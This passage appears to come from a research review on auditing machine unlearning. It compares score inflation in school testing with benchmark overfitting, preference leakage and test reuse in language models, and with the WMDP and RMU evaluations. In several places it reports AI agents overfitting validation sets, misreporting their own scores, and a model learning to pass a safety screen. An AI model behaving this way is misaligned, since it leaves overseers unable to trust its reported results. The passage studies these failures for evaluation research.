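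Two tests rarely share a scale, so researchers often express gains in standard deviations, dividing the rise in the average score by the typical spread of pupils' scores. For a sense of size, Klein and colleagues cite a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are average scores on the main test in an earlier and a later year, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the averages on the audit test, the estimate of inflation is

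$$(S_2-S_1)-(A_2-A_1)$$

Pupils may not try very hard on a test that does not count. If this lowers their audit test scores by 0.2 standard deviations every year, comparing $S_2$ directly with $A_2$ would show a gap of 0.2 unrelated to preparation, but the reduction cancels out of $A_2-A_1$. The same is true if the audit test is harder. However, if pupils lost interest over time and the reduction grew from 0.2 to 0.3, the formula would overstate inflation by 0.1. Koretz and Béguin therefore treat low effort as a smaller problem for trends than for levels, but still a problem.

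They list others that subtraction may not remove. Schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and the sample of schools may change by accident or design. People may also disagree about whether the second test covers the right material. Often no suitable second test exists, since NAEP is given in only three grades and not every year. Partly for these reasons, Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items inside the main test.

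### A district that had changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used a school district's old test to check scores on its replacement. The district, which they agreed not to name, was large, poor and urban, and it published every school's results on a commercial multiple-choice test. It used one test, which they call Test C, until 1986 and another, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers had had no reason to prepare students for it in four years.

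The results are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the seventh month of third grade, roughly when the district tested, and each tenth is one academic month. In the district's own reports, the typical school's maths score fell from 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C, to 3.7 in 1987, when Test B replaced it, then recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But when the 1990 pupils took the abandoned Test C, the typical school scored 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. On newer norms, comparable with those of Test B, this was 3.7, about the same as the 1987 pupils' result on Test B when it was unfamiliar.

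Koretz and colleagues made several other comparisons. The table gives the shortfall on the second test in academic months:

| Comparison | Sample | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1990 with Test C in 1986 | 36 schools | 4 | 4 |
| Test C with Test B, both in 1990 | 36 schools | 6 | About 0 |
| Test C with Test B, same pupils | About 750 pupils | 7 | 0 |
| A new test matched to Test B's content | 707 pupils in maths, 620 in reading | 7 | 3 |
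| A parallel form of Test B | 136 pupils in maths, 133 in reading | 1 | 1 |

The reading results are mixed. The typical school's reading score on Test B rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain to inflate. Koretz and colleagues had expected less inflation in reading, because earlier national comparisons had also found more in maths.

The parallel form was mainly a check on effort. Pupils took it a few weeks after Test B, and it had the same design but did not count. If they had stopped trying, their scores should have dropped. Their scores stayed within a month, or two percentile points, of their Test B scores in maths, reading and vocabulary. Koretz and colleagues point out that low effort could have lowered the scores while practice on Test B raised them, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects, which seems unlikely.

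Psychologists' and economists' usual objection to such comparisons is that different tests cover different things. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argues this forcefully, asking why anyone would expect two independently written tests to give the same result. Third-grade standards do vary considerably between states. Phelps found that North Carolina's included permutations and combinations, while those of Arizona, California and Tennessee did not. Teachers in the district may also have had good reasons to change what they taught between 1986 and 1990.

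That could account for some of the fall on Test C, but it is a poor explanation for the results of the new test. Shepard and two colleagues wrote the new test to match both Test B and the district's current curriculum. Its open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer made it harder, so the team first gave it in two other districts that were not preparing pupils for Test B in the same way. After they used those results to adjust for the difference in difficulty, a gap of seven months in maths remained.

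Phelps's other complaints are harder to answer. The study covered one district, never advanced beyond preliminary findings, and did not name its tests, so nobody else can compare their content or repeat the work. Koretz and colleagues say they had to agree to secrecy to get access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. Phelps also asks why pupils tried equally hard on the parallel form if Test B had high stakes. One possible answer is that the pressure fell on schools and teachers, and that eight-year-olds did not know or care which test counted.

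Inflation varied widely between schools. In maths, one school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Another five scored slightly higher on Test C. A parent choosing between schools by their Test B scores could easily have picked the weaker one.

### Kentucky, where the test was meant to be worth teaching to

Many educators hoped to avoid this by writing better tests. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools largely by their progress on KIRIS, an assessment that asked pupils to carry out tasks more complex than multiple-choice questions. A chapter from the Hoover Institution cites an estimate by Lawrence Picus that the programme cost between \$120 million and \$254 million in the 1995–96 school year.

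Scores on Kentucky's state test rose quickly. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared the gains with results on other tests, including NAEP, to see how much pupils had learned. Gains were much larger on the state test than on the others. In Education Week (2008), Koretz ranks Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature and uses it to argue against the claim that a test aligned with the curriculum is safe to teach to.

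Kentucky also had a gain that remained after an audit. Its fourth-graders did better on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994, but critics wondered whether the state had improved its average by excluding more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken Kentucky's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first announced. This makes it likely that reading had improved, though by less than KIRIS scores suggested. However, the correction relied on results from the state's test, which NAEP was supposed to check.

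### The Texas miracle

The comparison is better documented in Texas. High school pupils had to pass the state's test, TAAS, to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared TAAS with NAEP using public data. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, which implies inflation of 0.18. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, as much as 0.49 in one group, but pupils of colour together gained only 0.15 on NAEP. NAEP scores were also rising outside Texas, so these modest gains were not unique to the state.

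The results for fourth-grade maths were different. NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, depending on the group, clearly faster than in the rest of the country. TAAS scores rose faster still, so only part of the TAAS gain generalised to NAEP. This comparison is less exact than the one for reading because NAEP tested maths in 1992 and 1996, while the TAAS figures run from 1994 to 1998.

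The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils. The gap grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS, to about half the size of NAEP's. Klein and colleagues consider whether TAAS was too easy, so that strong pupils reached the top score and had no room to improve. This could explain some of the narrowing, but it would also have held down the overall gain on TAAS, so with a harder test that gain would have been even further from NAEP's.

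In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the same pupils took TAAS. Individual pupils' TAAS maths scores correlated at 0.46 with their scores on an open-ended maths test. For school averages, where correlations are normally higher, the figure was 0.02, though school averages on the three other tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. TAAS could therefore distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones, but it was nearly useless for telling which schools had stronger pupils. One would expect this pattern if schools differed greatly in how intensively they prepared for TAAS. Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise because they tested only 20 schools, all from one part of the state and not chosen to represent it.

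Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that faster progress is unsurprising on a test matched to the state's curriculum. (The title refers to a second RAND study, which found that Texas pupils scored above comparable pupils elsewhere on NAEP. The two findings are compatible, because pupils can do well while their state's test exaggerates their progress.) The strength of the objection depends on what the scores are meant to show. If Texans only wanted to know whether children had learned the Texas curriculum, NAEP would understate the progress that mattered. Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and maths could be so different in Texas from everywhere else. They did not compare the two tests in detail, so it is impossible to say how much of the 0.18 comes from differences in content.

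Changes in which pupils were tested are unlikely to explain why Texas gained less on NAEP than on TAAS. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP while other states excluded fewer, and that more Texas pupils were dropping out or repeating a year. These changes would tend to raise the state's NAEP average, so pupils may have improved even less than their NAEP scores suggest.

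### Chicago, later work and a permanent audit

Some school districts already give a second test with lower stakes, and Koretz and Béguin note that researchers have used such tests as audits. Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago is one example. Neal lists it among six works that found scores on two tests of the same subject diverging after one test became high-stakes. Typically, scores on the high-stakes test rise, while scores on the other rise much more slowly or not at all. Neal accepts that this is not conclusive, because no two tests have identical content, but finds many of the results hard to explain without score inflation.

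In 2016, Jennings and Lauen examined how No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that required states to hold schools accountable for test results, affected several measures of learning. They argued that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to differences in how educators perceive and respond to outside pressure. That would fit the large differences between schools in the 1991 study. An entry in the Nonpartisan Education Review criticizes them and others before them for not controlling for how schools administered the tests or what the tests contained.

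Most of these audits used tests that existed for some other reason, but England built the National Reference Test for the purpose. Since 2017, a sample of pupils has taken it in English and maths each year, a few weeks before the GCSE exams they sit at about 16. The questions are secret and stay largely the same. Neither pupils nor schools receive results, so they have little reason to prepare. The exams regulator, Ofqual, uses the test to see whether standards have really changed from one year group to the next, which helps it decide whether exam boards should award more high grades. The test measures the whole country, not individual schools, so it could miss severe score inflation in a few of them.

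### Do high stakes or lax security cause inflation?

Phelps calls score inflation real and common in *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, but disagrees about its cause. Phelps argued in 2017 that lax security is both necessary and sufficient for inflation, whatever the stakes. On this view, schools that keep the same test papers for years and let teachers see them will get rising scores even if nobody's job depends on the results. The remedy would be sealed papers, outside supervisors and new questions.

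His best evidence is that nearly all the tests John Cannell exposed as inflated in the 1980s had no formal consequences for anyone. Administrators could still boast about the scores, and apparently that was incentive enough. This objection is valid, because scores can be inflated without formal high stakes, and the audit studies did not separate the effect of stakes from everything else that affects a score.

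The evidence that lax security explains all of the inflation is weaker. Using Cannell's data, Phelps estimated how far each state's scores exceeded what its NAEP results would predict. The average excess was 8.9 percentage points in states with tight security and 10.6 in those with lax security, a small difference given that the groups contained only six and twelve states. In a regression on 20 states that controlled for other factors, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, but the result was well within the range of chance ($p=0.61$). Phelps concedes that this is a poor test of the theory, since states often ran several tests and may have described the security of a different one. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, but Phelps had used NAEP scores to calculate inflation, so at least part of that relationship could be a product of the calculation.

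The parallel form in the 1991 study is better evidence on this point. Pupils did no worse on this version of Test B, which had different questions, as they should have if teachers had simply leaked the original ones. Yet they fell seven months behind on a test of the same maths that looked different. In Texas, the state published the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next year, though it kept the format and content very similar. Teachers could still cheat, because they gave TAAS to their own pupils, but last year's answers were of little use to them.

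Phelps also claims that secure, high-stakes exams, including the SAT for university admission and professional licensing exams, are free of inflation. For the SAT, Phelps's reasoning is that average scores fell. But falling scores can still be inflated if knowledge fell further, and checking for this requires a second test. The accountancy exam's pass rate dropped when its format changed, which is at least a reason to doubt that licensing exams are immune.

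Phelps's argument about small coaching effects is stronger. He cites a review of 21 comparisons in which coaching for the SAT raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on maths. Tricks alone might therefore not explain a gap like the one in Texas. However, schools teach their pupils for years and can also use reallocation, which a short course in exam technique does not use.

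### What carries over to unlearning

It matters more to a developer whether a narrow, predictable test was enough to allow score inflation in schools than whether stakes or security caused it. A benchmark reused in an unlearning loop has the same two weaknesses. The loop has no equivalent of teachers' incentives, but an optimiser can exploit a predictable test without them.

Held-out questions may fail to reveal that a model retains a capability, because holding back half of a question bank is much like writing a second form of Test B. In the district, a parallel form showed a gap of one month, while tests of a different design showed a gap of seven months. An unlearned model could likewise score equally low on both halves of the bank and still answer questions that another author wrote in another style.

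A bored pupil does badly on the audit test, which makes inflation look larger than it is. Effort has no direct equivalent in a model, but a model can also fail a question for reasons other than ignorance, and this can make inflation look smaller. A model that unlearning has damaged may do badly on *every* test, so the audit score falls along with the main one and the removal looks genuine. To tell the difference, a developer would need to ask the model harmless questions in the same format.

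Some of the difficulties in schools largely disappear in an audit of unlearning. The original model is still available for comparison, and there is no equivalent of pupils missing from the sample. The dispute over content is also easier to settle in principle, since a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability cares little whether it appears on a particular syllabus. The developer still has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, or an audit could penalise the model for keeping harmless knowledge that the retain set was meant to protect.

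The size of the inflation in schools does not indicate its size in unlearning. Seven academic months cannot be converted into percentage points on a benchmark, and even two benchmarks can be hard to compare. Suppose a model takes a main test and a harder audit test, both with four options per question, and unlearning lowers its accuracy from 60% to 30% on the main test and from 50% to 40% on the audit. Corrected for guessing, the model has lost 86% of the knowledge it showed on the main test but only 40% of what it showed on the audit. The raw falls of 30 and 10 points would be misleading without the starting scores.

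The Texas results also give a reason to doubt that an inflated benchmark still ranks unlearning methods correctly. TAAS could separate strong pupils from weak ones while failing to rank the schools that had prepared them. In unlearning, the method or forget set that changed the model corresponds to the school, so a benchmark might reliably distinguish a knowledgeable model from an ignorant one but still rank the methods wrongly.

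## Machine learning experiments on related judges and reused tests

Machine learning researchers have studied two features of the test-and-unlearn loop, though mostly outside unlearning. They have looked at using the same model, or a closely related one, to write the training data and judge the result, and at reusing one test many times while improving a model. A related judge can heavily bias scores when it grades free-form answers. Reusing a test has done less harm than theorists feared, as long as researchers used it only to choose between models and did not train on its contents.

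### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small language model on text from a stronger one, then ask a strong model to judge the small one's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the team behind WMDP) tested what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. The small model, or student, picks up the writer's habits of style and layout. A related judge tends to favour the same habits, so it scores the student higher than the quality of its answers justifies. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

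They define three kinds of relationship between writer and judge. The two may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, meaning that developers made it by training the other further or by training a new model on the other's output. Or the two may belong to one family, such as versions of GPT, which usually share a basic design and much of their training data.

To measure the bias, they train two students on text from two different writers, then have both writers judge the students against each other. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of writer $i$. The preference leakage score is

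$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right),\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

where $A(i,j)$ is the average win rate of writer $i$'s student across the two judges. In an invented case, each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, and the other judge gives that student only 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that. The same holds for the other student, so the score is 20%.

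For the main experiment, Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from a public collection of instructions and had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each write answers to them. They trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Both were versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, since that training might have included text from other models. The students then answered 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks on which a language model compares free-form answers. These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks:

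| Pair of writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Two judges would produce a score of 23.6% if each gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other student 38%. That difference is easily enough to change which student looks better.

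The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 are harder to interpret, because the formula measures disagreement between two judges rather than error against a correct ranking. Perhaps neither judge favours its own student, and all the leakage in the table comes from Gemini. Or GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 may have such similar preferences that each favours the other's student as much as its own. In the second case, replacing GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3 as the judge would not provide an independent check.

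Closer relationships generally produced more leakage. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between writer and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
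| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the related writer. Li and colleagues tried mixtures with 10% to 70% of such data and found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared. The score fell to 5.2% under a different training method, in which the writer only chose between pairs of answers and did not supply the text.

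Much of the bias seems to come from style and layout. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style but keep the meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor way to look for leakage.

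Human judgments provide the outside standard that the leakage score lacks. On answers that people had already compared, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly preferred a model trained on output from GPT-4's own family 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the rival. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, but adjusting the judge's scores using held-out examples cut it to 7.3 points.

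### What an answer key does and does not prevent

Marking against an answer key removes the most direct route for preference leakage. The program only checks whether a letter matches the key, so a model gains nothing by writing like its judge. Li and colleagues' results support this, with the least leakage on questions that have a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming. UNCD's four-option questions should therefore be much less exposed to leakage than free-form judging, even though GPT-4o both wrote them and selected the extra forget set.

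The questions and the answer key can still be biased. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write benchmarks in maths and language understanding, then tested every model on every benchmark. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models to adjust for differences in difficulty. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths benchmark than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on both maths tests, a model that also scored 60% on the human-written test would score about 66% on its own.

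Most of this advantage came from mistakes in the answer key. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key often gives the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and gets a mark for it. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in maths at 0.092, compared with 0.025 for choosing topics that suited the model and 0.021 for familiar wording. (They measured the three separately, so the figures do not add up to the total. They also used another language model in place of human annotators for part of the work.)

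Shared mistakes should matter less in UNCD, because the models it tested had not written its answer key. Gaps common to GPT-4o's questions and its forget text are a more serious concern. The low figure of 0.025 for topics is little reassurance because it measures how much a model benefits from choosing its own topics, not whether its tests and training data share gaps.

A second study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), separated writing the test from marking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated them into English and judged the translations. The researchers compared the rank each model gave itself, out of three, with the average rank it got from the other two. When the models only wrote the texts and an unrelated program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher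 on its own test. When they also judged, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

The bias was much weaker when the texts were in English, which all three models write well and with more variety. In a separate test on chat questions, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba. A benchmark written in English is probably safer, but it can still favor the model that wrote it.

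Both studies found that variety reduces the problem. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues reduced the bias by keeping only the texts that least resembled the writer's other texts. Yuan and colleagues had several models revise one another's topics, wording and answers, then combined the models' benchmarks, which raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. These results support Lang and colleagues' suggestion to use more than one model to generate evaluation data.

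In these experiments, the writer's habits distorted the results without any attempt to exploit the test. Repeated attempts can make the problem worse. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that a data-writing model could pass a safety screen after enough practice against it.

### Why reusing a test undermines its error bars

A test with a different author can still become unreliable through repeated use. When researchers calculate a score's margin of error, they usually assume that nobody used the test questions to develop the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that reusing a test breaks this assumption because later models are no longer independent of the test data.

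Trying many models on one test is a bigger problem when earlier results influence which models are tried next. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, mentions a well-known cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne. If they test enough colours, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence if they list all the colours beforehand. The correction is harder if each result influences what they test next, because they would then have to allow for every test they *might* have run if earlier results had been different.

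A standard formula shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose a test has $n$ questions and the development process could have ended in any of $M$ models, depending on the feedback it received. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the final model's score and its true accuracy is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The next table applies the formula to a test of 1,000 questions, at 95% confidence. The developer gets ten rounds of feedback before the final model:

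| Feedback in each round | Possible histories ($M$) | Largest gap the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Whether the score improved | $2^{10}$ | 7.3 points |
| The exact score | $1{,}001^{10}$ | 19 points |
| Which questions the model got right | $2^{10{,}000}$ | Over 100 points, so no guarantee |

These are worst-case limits, not forecasts. They show that the amount of information in the feedback matters more than the number of tests. The limit for a thousand models chosen in advance is almost the same as the limit for ten yes-or-no answers.

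Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the danger of reusing a holdout set by using data that contained no real pattern. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by a coin toss. Half the examples were for training and half were held out for testing. An imaginary analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept those that pointed the same way in the holdout half, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves. On fresh data it scored 50%, no better than guessing, even though the analyst had checked every measurement on the holdout half.

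Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its average performance on the training and holdout sets. If the averages are close, the program returns only the training figure, so the analyst learns little more than that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering. The threshold and the noise make it difficult to learn anything about individual holdout examples. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain, but the accuracies it reported could be off by about four points.

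An unlearning loop could use the same method, with one set of questions for diagnosis and another accessible only through the program. The results would have to be less detailed, because asking about every topic separately would use up the budget faster. Like any split of a single question bank, this one would not reveal gaps common to both sets.

A simpler approach is to replace the test. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one only for development. This suits a loop with few enough rounds that someone can write new questions for each.

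### Old benchmarks held up better than expected

By the late 2010s, researchers had used the same image tests for years, and many suspected that the scores overstated progress. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new versions of two of the tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new version of ImageNet.

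The drops in accuracy did not suggest overuse of the old tests. Researchers had probably tuned more heavily to CIFAR-10, which is smaller and requires less computing, but Recht and colleagues found no sign that its models had adapted more to their test. Models that did better on an old test also did better on the new one. In an earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the best models had an even larger lead on new images. If that lead had come from years of tuning to particular images, it should have shrunk. More likely, the new images were slightly different or harder, despite the care taken to match them to the old ones.

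Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, lets competitors submit many times and see their score on a public part of the test, but a private part decides the final ranking. A 2019 study of about a hundred of these competitions by Roelofs and colleagues also found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public part, as Arora and Zhang (2021) report in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the public scores a remarkably good guide to the private ranking, even with thousands of teams in some competitions.

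These large studies of real practice are evidence against the idea that reusing a test always ruins it. Accuracy still fell by up to 15 points, even though reuse was apparently not the cause, so evaluators should run any new test on both the original model and the unlearned model.

The more recent *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of reuse directly, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language tasks. Each run tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and the researchers picked the best combination once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test itself. Picking on the test always raised the average result, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.8 points on the other tasks. When the settings for every design were picked on the test,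 the rankings hardly changed, although one pair of nearly equal designs swapped places in two tasks. When only one design's settings were picked this way, that design often overtook a rival unfairly.

Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they chose unlearning settings by their results on WMDP, which suggests that the inflation in their figures is small. In a loop, however, each result can influence the next attempt. Fregonara and colleagues chose all their settings at random, and they acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

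Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed earlier experiments in which researchers had tuned settings on validation data. In about 40% of the runs, tuning led to a worse choice than one tried earlier in the run. The harm was usually mild but occasionally severe.

AI agents that carry out research may have more trouble. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents tried to reach medal-winning scores on old Kaggle problems. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to repeated use of the same validation data and partly to agents reporting misleading scores for their own work. The gap probably overstates both problems, because choosing the entry with the best test score would gain some medals by luck even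 if the validation data were sound.

### Choosing a model compared with writing its training data

The reassuring results come mostly from cases where researchers built several models without training on the test, then used the test to choose between them. This kind of selection can favor a model that scored well by luck, but it is limited to the models already built. Training on material drawn from the test can produce a model that does well only on that test.

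In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) observed both kinds of behaviour in the same type of agent. They had Claude-based agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. In the first set of experiments, the agents submitted each model to a validation test and saw only its score. After up to several hundred attempts, validation results still closely matched results on held-out data that the agents never saw. The agents did just as well when told only whether the latest model had beaten the previous best.

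In the second set, which was meant to provoke overfitting, the agents could read the validation examples, and their instructions were to maximise validation performance at all costs. They often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 points where the validation result had improved, it was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The same agents can therefore overfit badly when test content is available for training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from access alone, because the instructions were also new and some tasks had smaller validation sets or deliberately incorrect labels.

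Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They condensed each agent's method into a very short description and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent could usually match the original result if the method was good in general, but not if the gain depended on particular validation examples, since a short description has no room for them. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), this check caught all 38 cases of overfitting and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

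A study of Chatbot Arena allows a similar comparison for language models. Users of this website ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best score. To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap is about what chance would produce, but a company could still have published the higher score.

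Training on Arena questions had a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of data from the site, then tested them on Arena-Hard, which uses questions from the same source:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

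The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the general knowledge exam MMLU did not improve. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Some of the gain may be real, because a model can get better at answering users' questions without learning more exam facts. A fairer audit would use conversations from another source. About 7% of the Arena's questions from December 2024 also reappeared word for word the following month, so training on one month's questions includes some direct practice for the next month's test.

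An unlearning loop can resemble either case, depending on what passes from the test to the training data. If the loop runs several prepared forget sets and keeps the one with the lowest score, it is selecting. If it gives the questions the model got right to a program that writes new forget data, it is training on test content, and the good record of Kaggle and ImageNet provides little evidence about the result.

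UNCD-Agent falls between the two. It assembles new training data in response to a diagnosis, but the feedback it describes is only the name of one domain. If there are 14 domains to choose from, that is too little information to realistically reveal the answers to particular questions. If we treat the 1,338 questions on privilege escalation as a random sample, the worst-case formula gives a limit of 3.7 points for a model developed without feedback and 4.9 points for one whose developers chose among 14 domains.

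The calculation leaves out other channels. Bertran and colleagues point out that their limits would fail if an agent already remembered validation examples from its original training. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the forget text in UNCD, which creates another channel, because the two may share features that did not pass through the diagnosis.

A developer could test for some of this by adapting Bertran and colleagues' check. The developer would give the words "privilege escalation" to an unrelated system with no access to the benchmark, have it assemble its own forget set, and repeat the unlearning. A similar removal score would suggest that the first result did not depend on GPT-4o's double role. A much smaller score would be ambiguous, because the second system might have chosen worse text.

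## Re-tests of unlearned models with questions kept out of training

Questioning an unlearned model in ways its training did not cover should reveal whether its removal score is inflated. Several teams have run such re-tests since 2024, on models that had gone through ordinary unlearning rather than a loop like UNCD-Agent. Their results therefore show how misleading a score can be even when no diagnosis steers the training. The findings depend on how the re-test differs from the original test. New questions of the same kind have recovered little, but questions that lead to a fact without naming its subject have, in the worst case, recovered most of what the model knew before unlearning.

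### What WMDP's questions share with its forget sets

The hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP already keeps its questions out of training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted methods that could remove a model's knowledge of a whole field using only a sample of it, so in *The WMDP Benchmark* they assumed that developers would not use the questions for unlearning. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

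The biology questions and the biology forget set still share source material. The forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, including papers that the question writers had worked from. A low biology score therefore shows that a model has lost material from papers it was trained to forget, which is weaker evidence of capability removal than losing material from papers outside the forget set. For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass", then kept only passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detail about attacks.

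Li and colleagues introduced the unlearning method RMU along with the benchmark, and it appears in nearly every re-test. RMU works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ the original model's activations for the same token. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

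where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes the activations for every token of forget text towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on retain text where they were. Neither term involves answering questions, so RMU has no direct way to learn tricks specific to the four-option format.

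RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its general knowledge score on MMLU fell by only one point. Li and colleagues checked the biology result against 122 biology questions they had withdrawn while building the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

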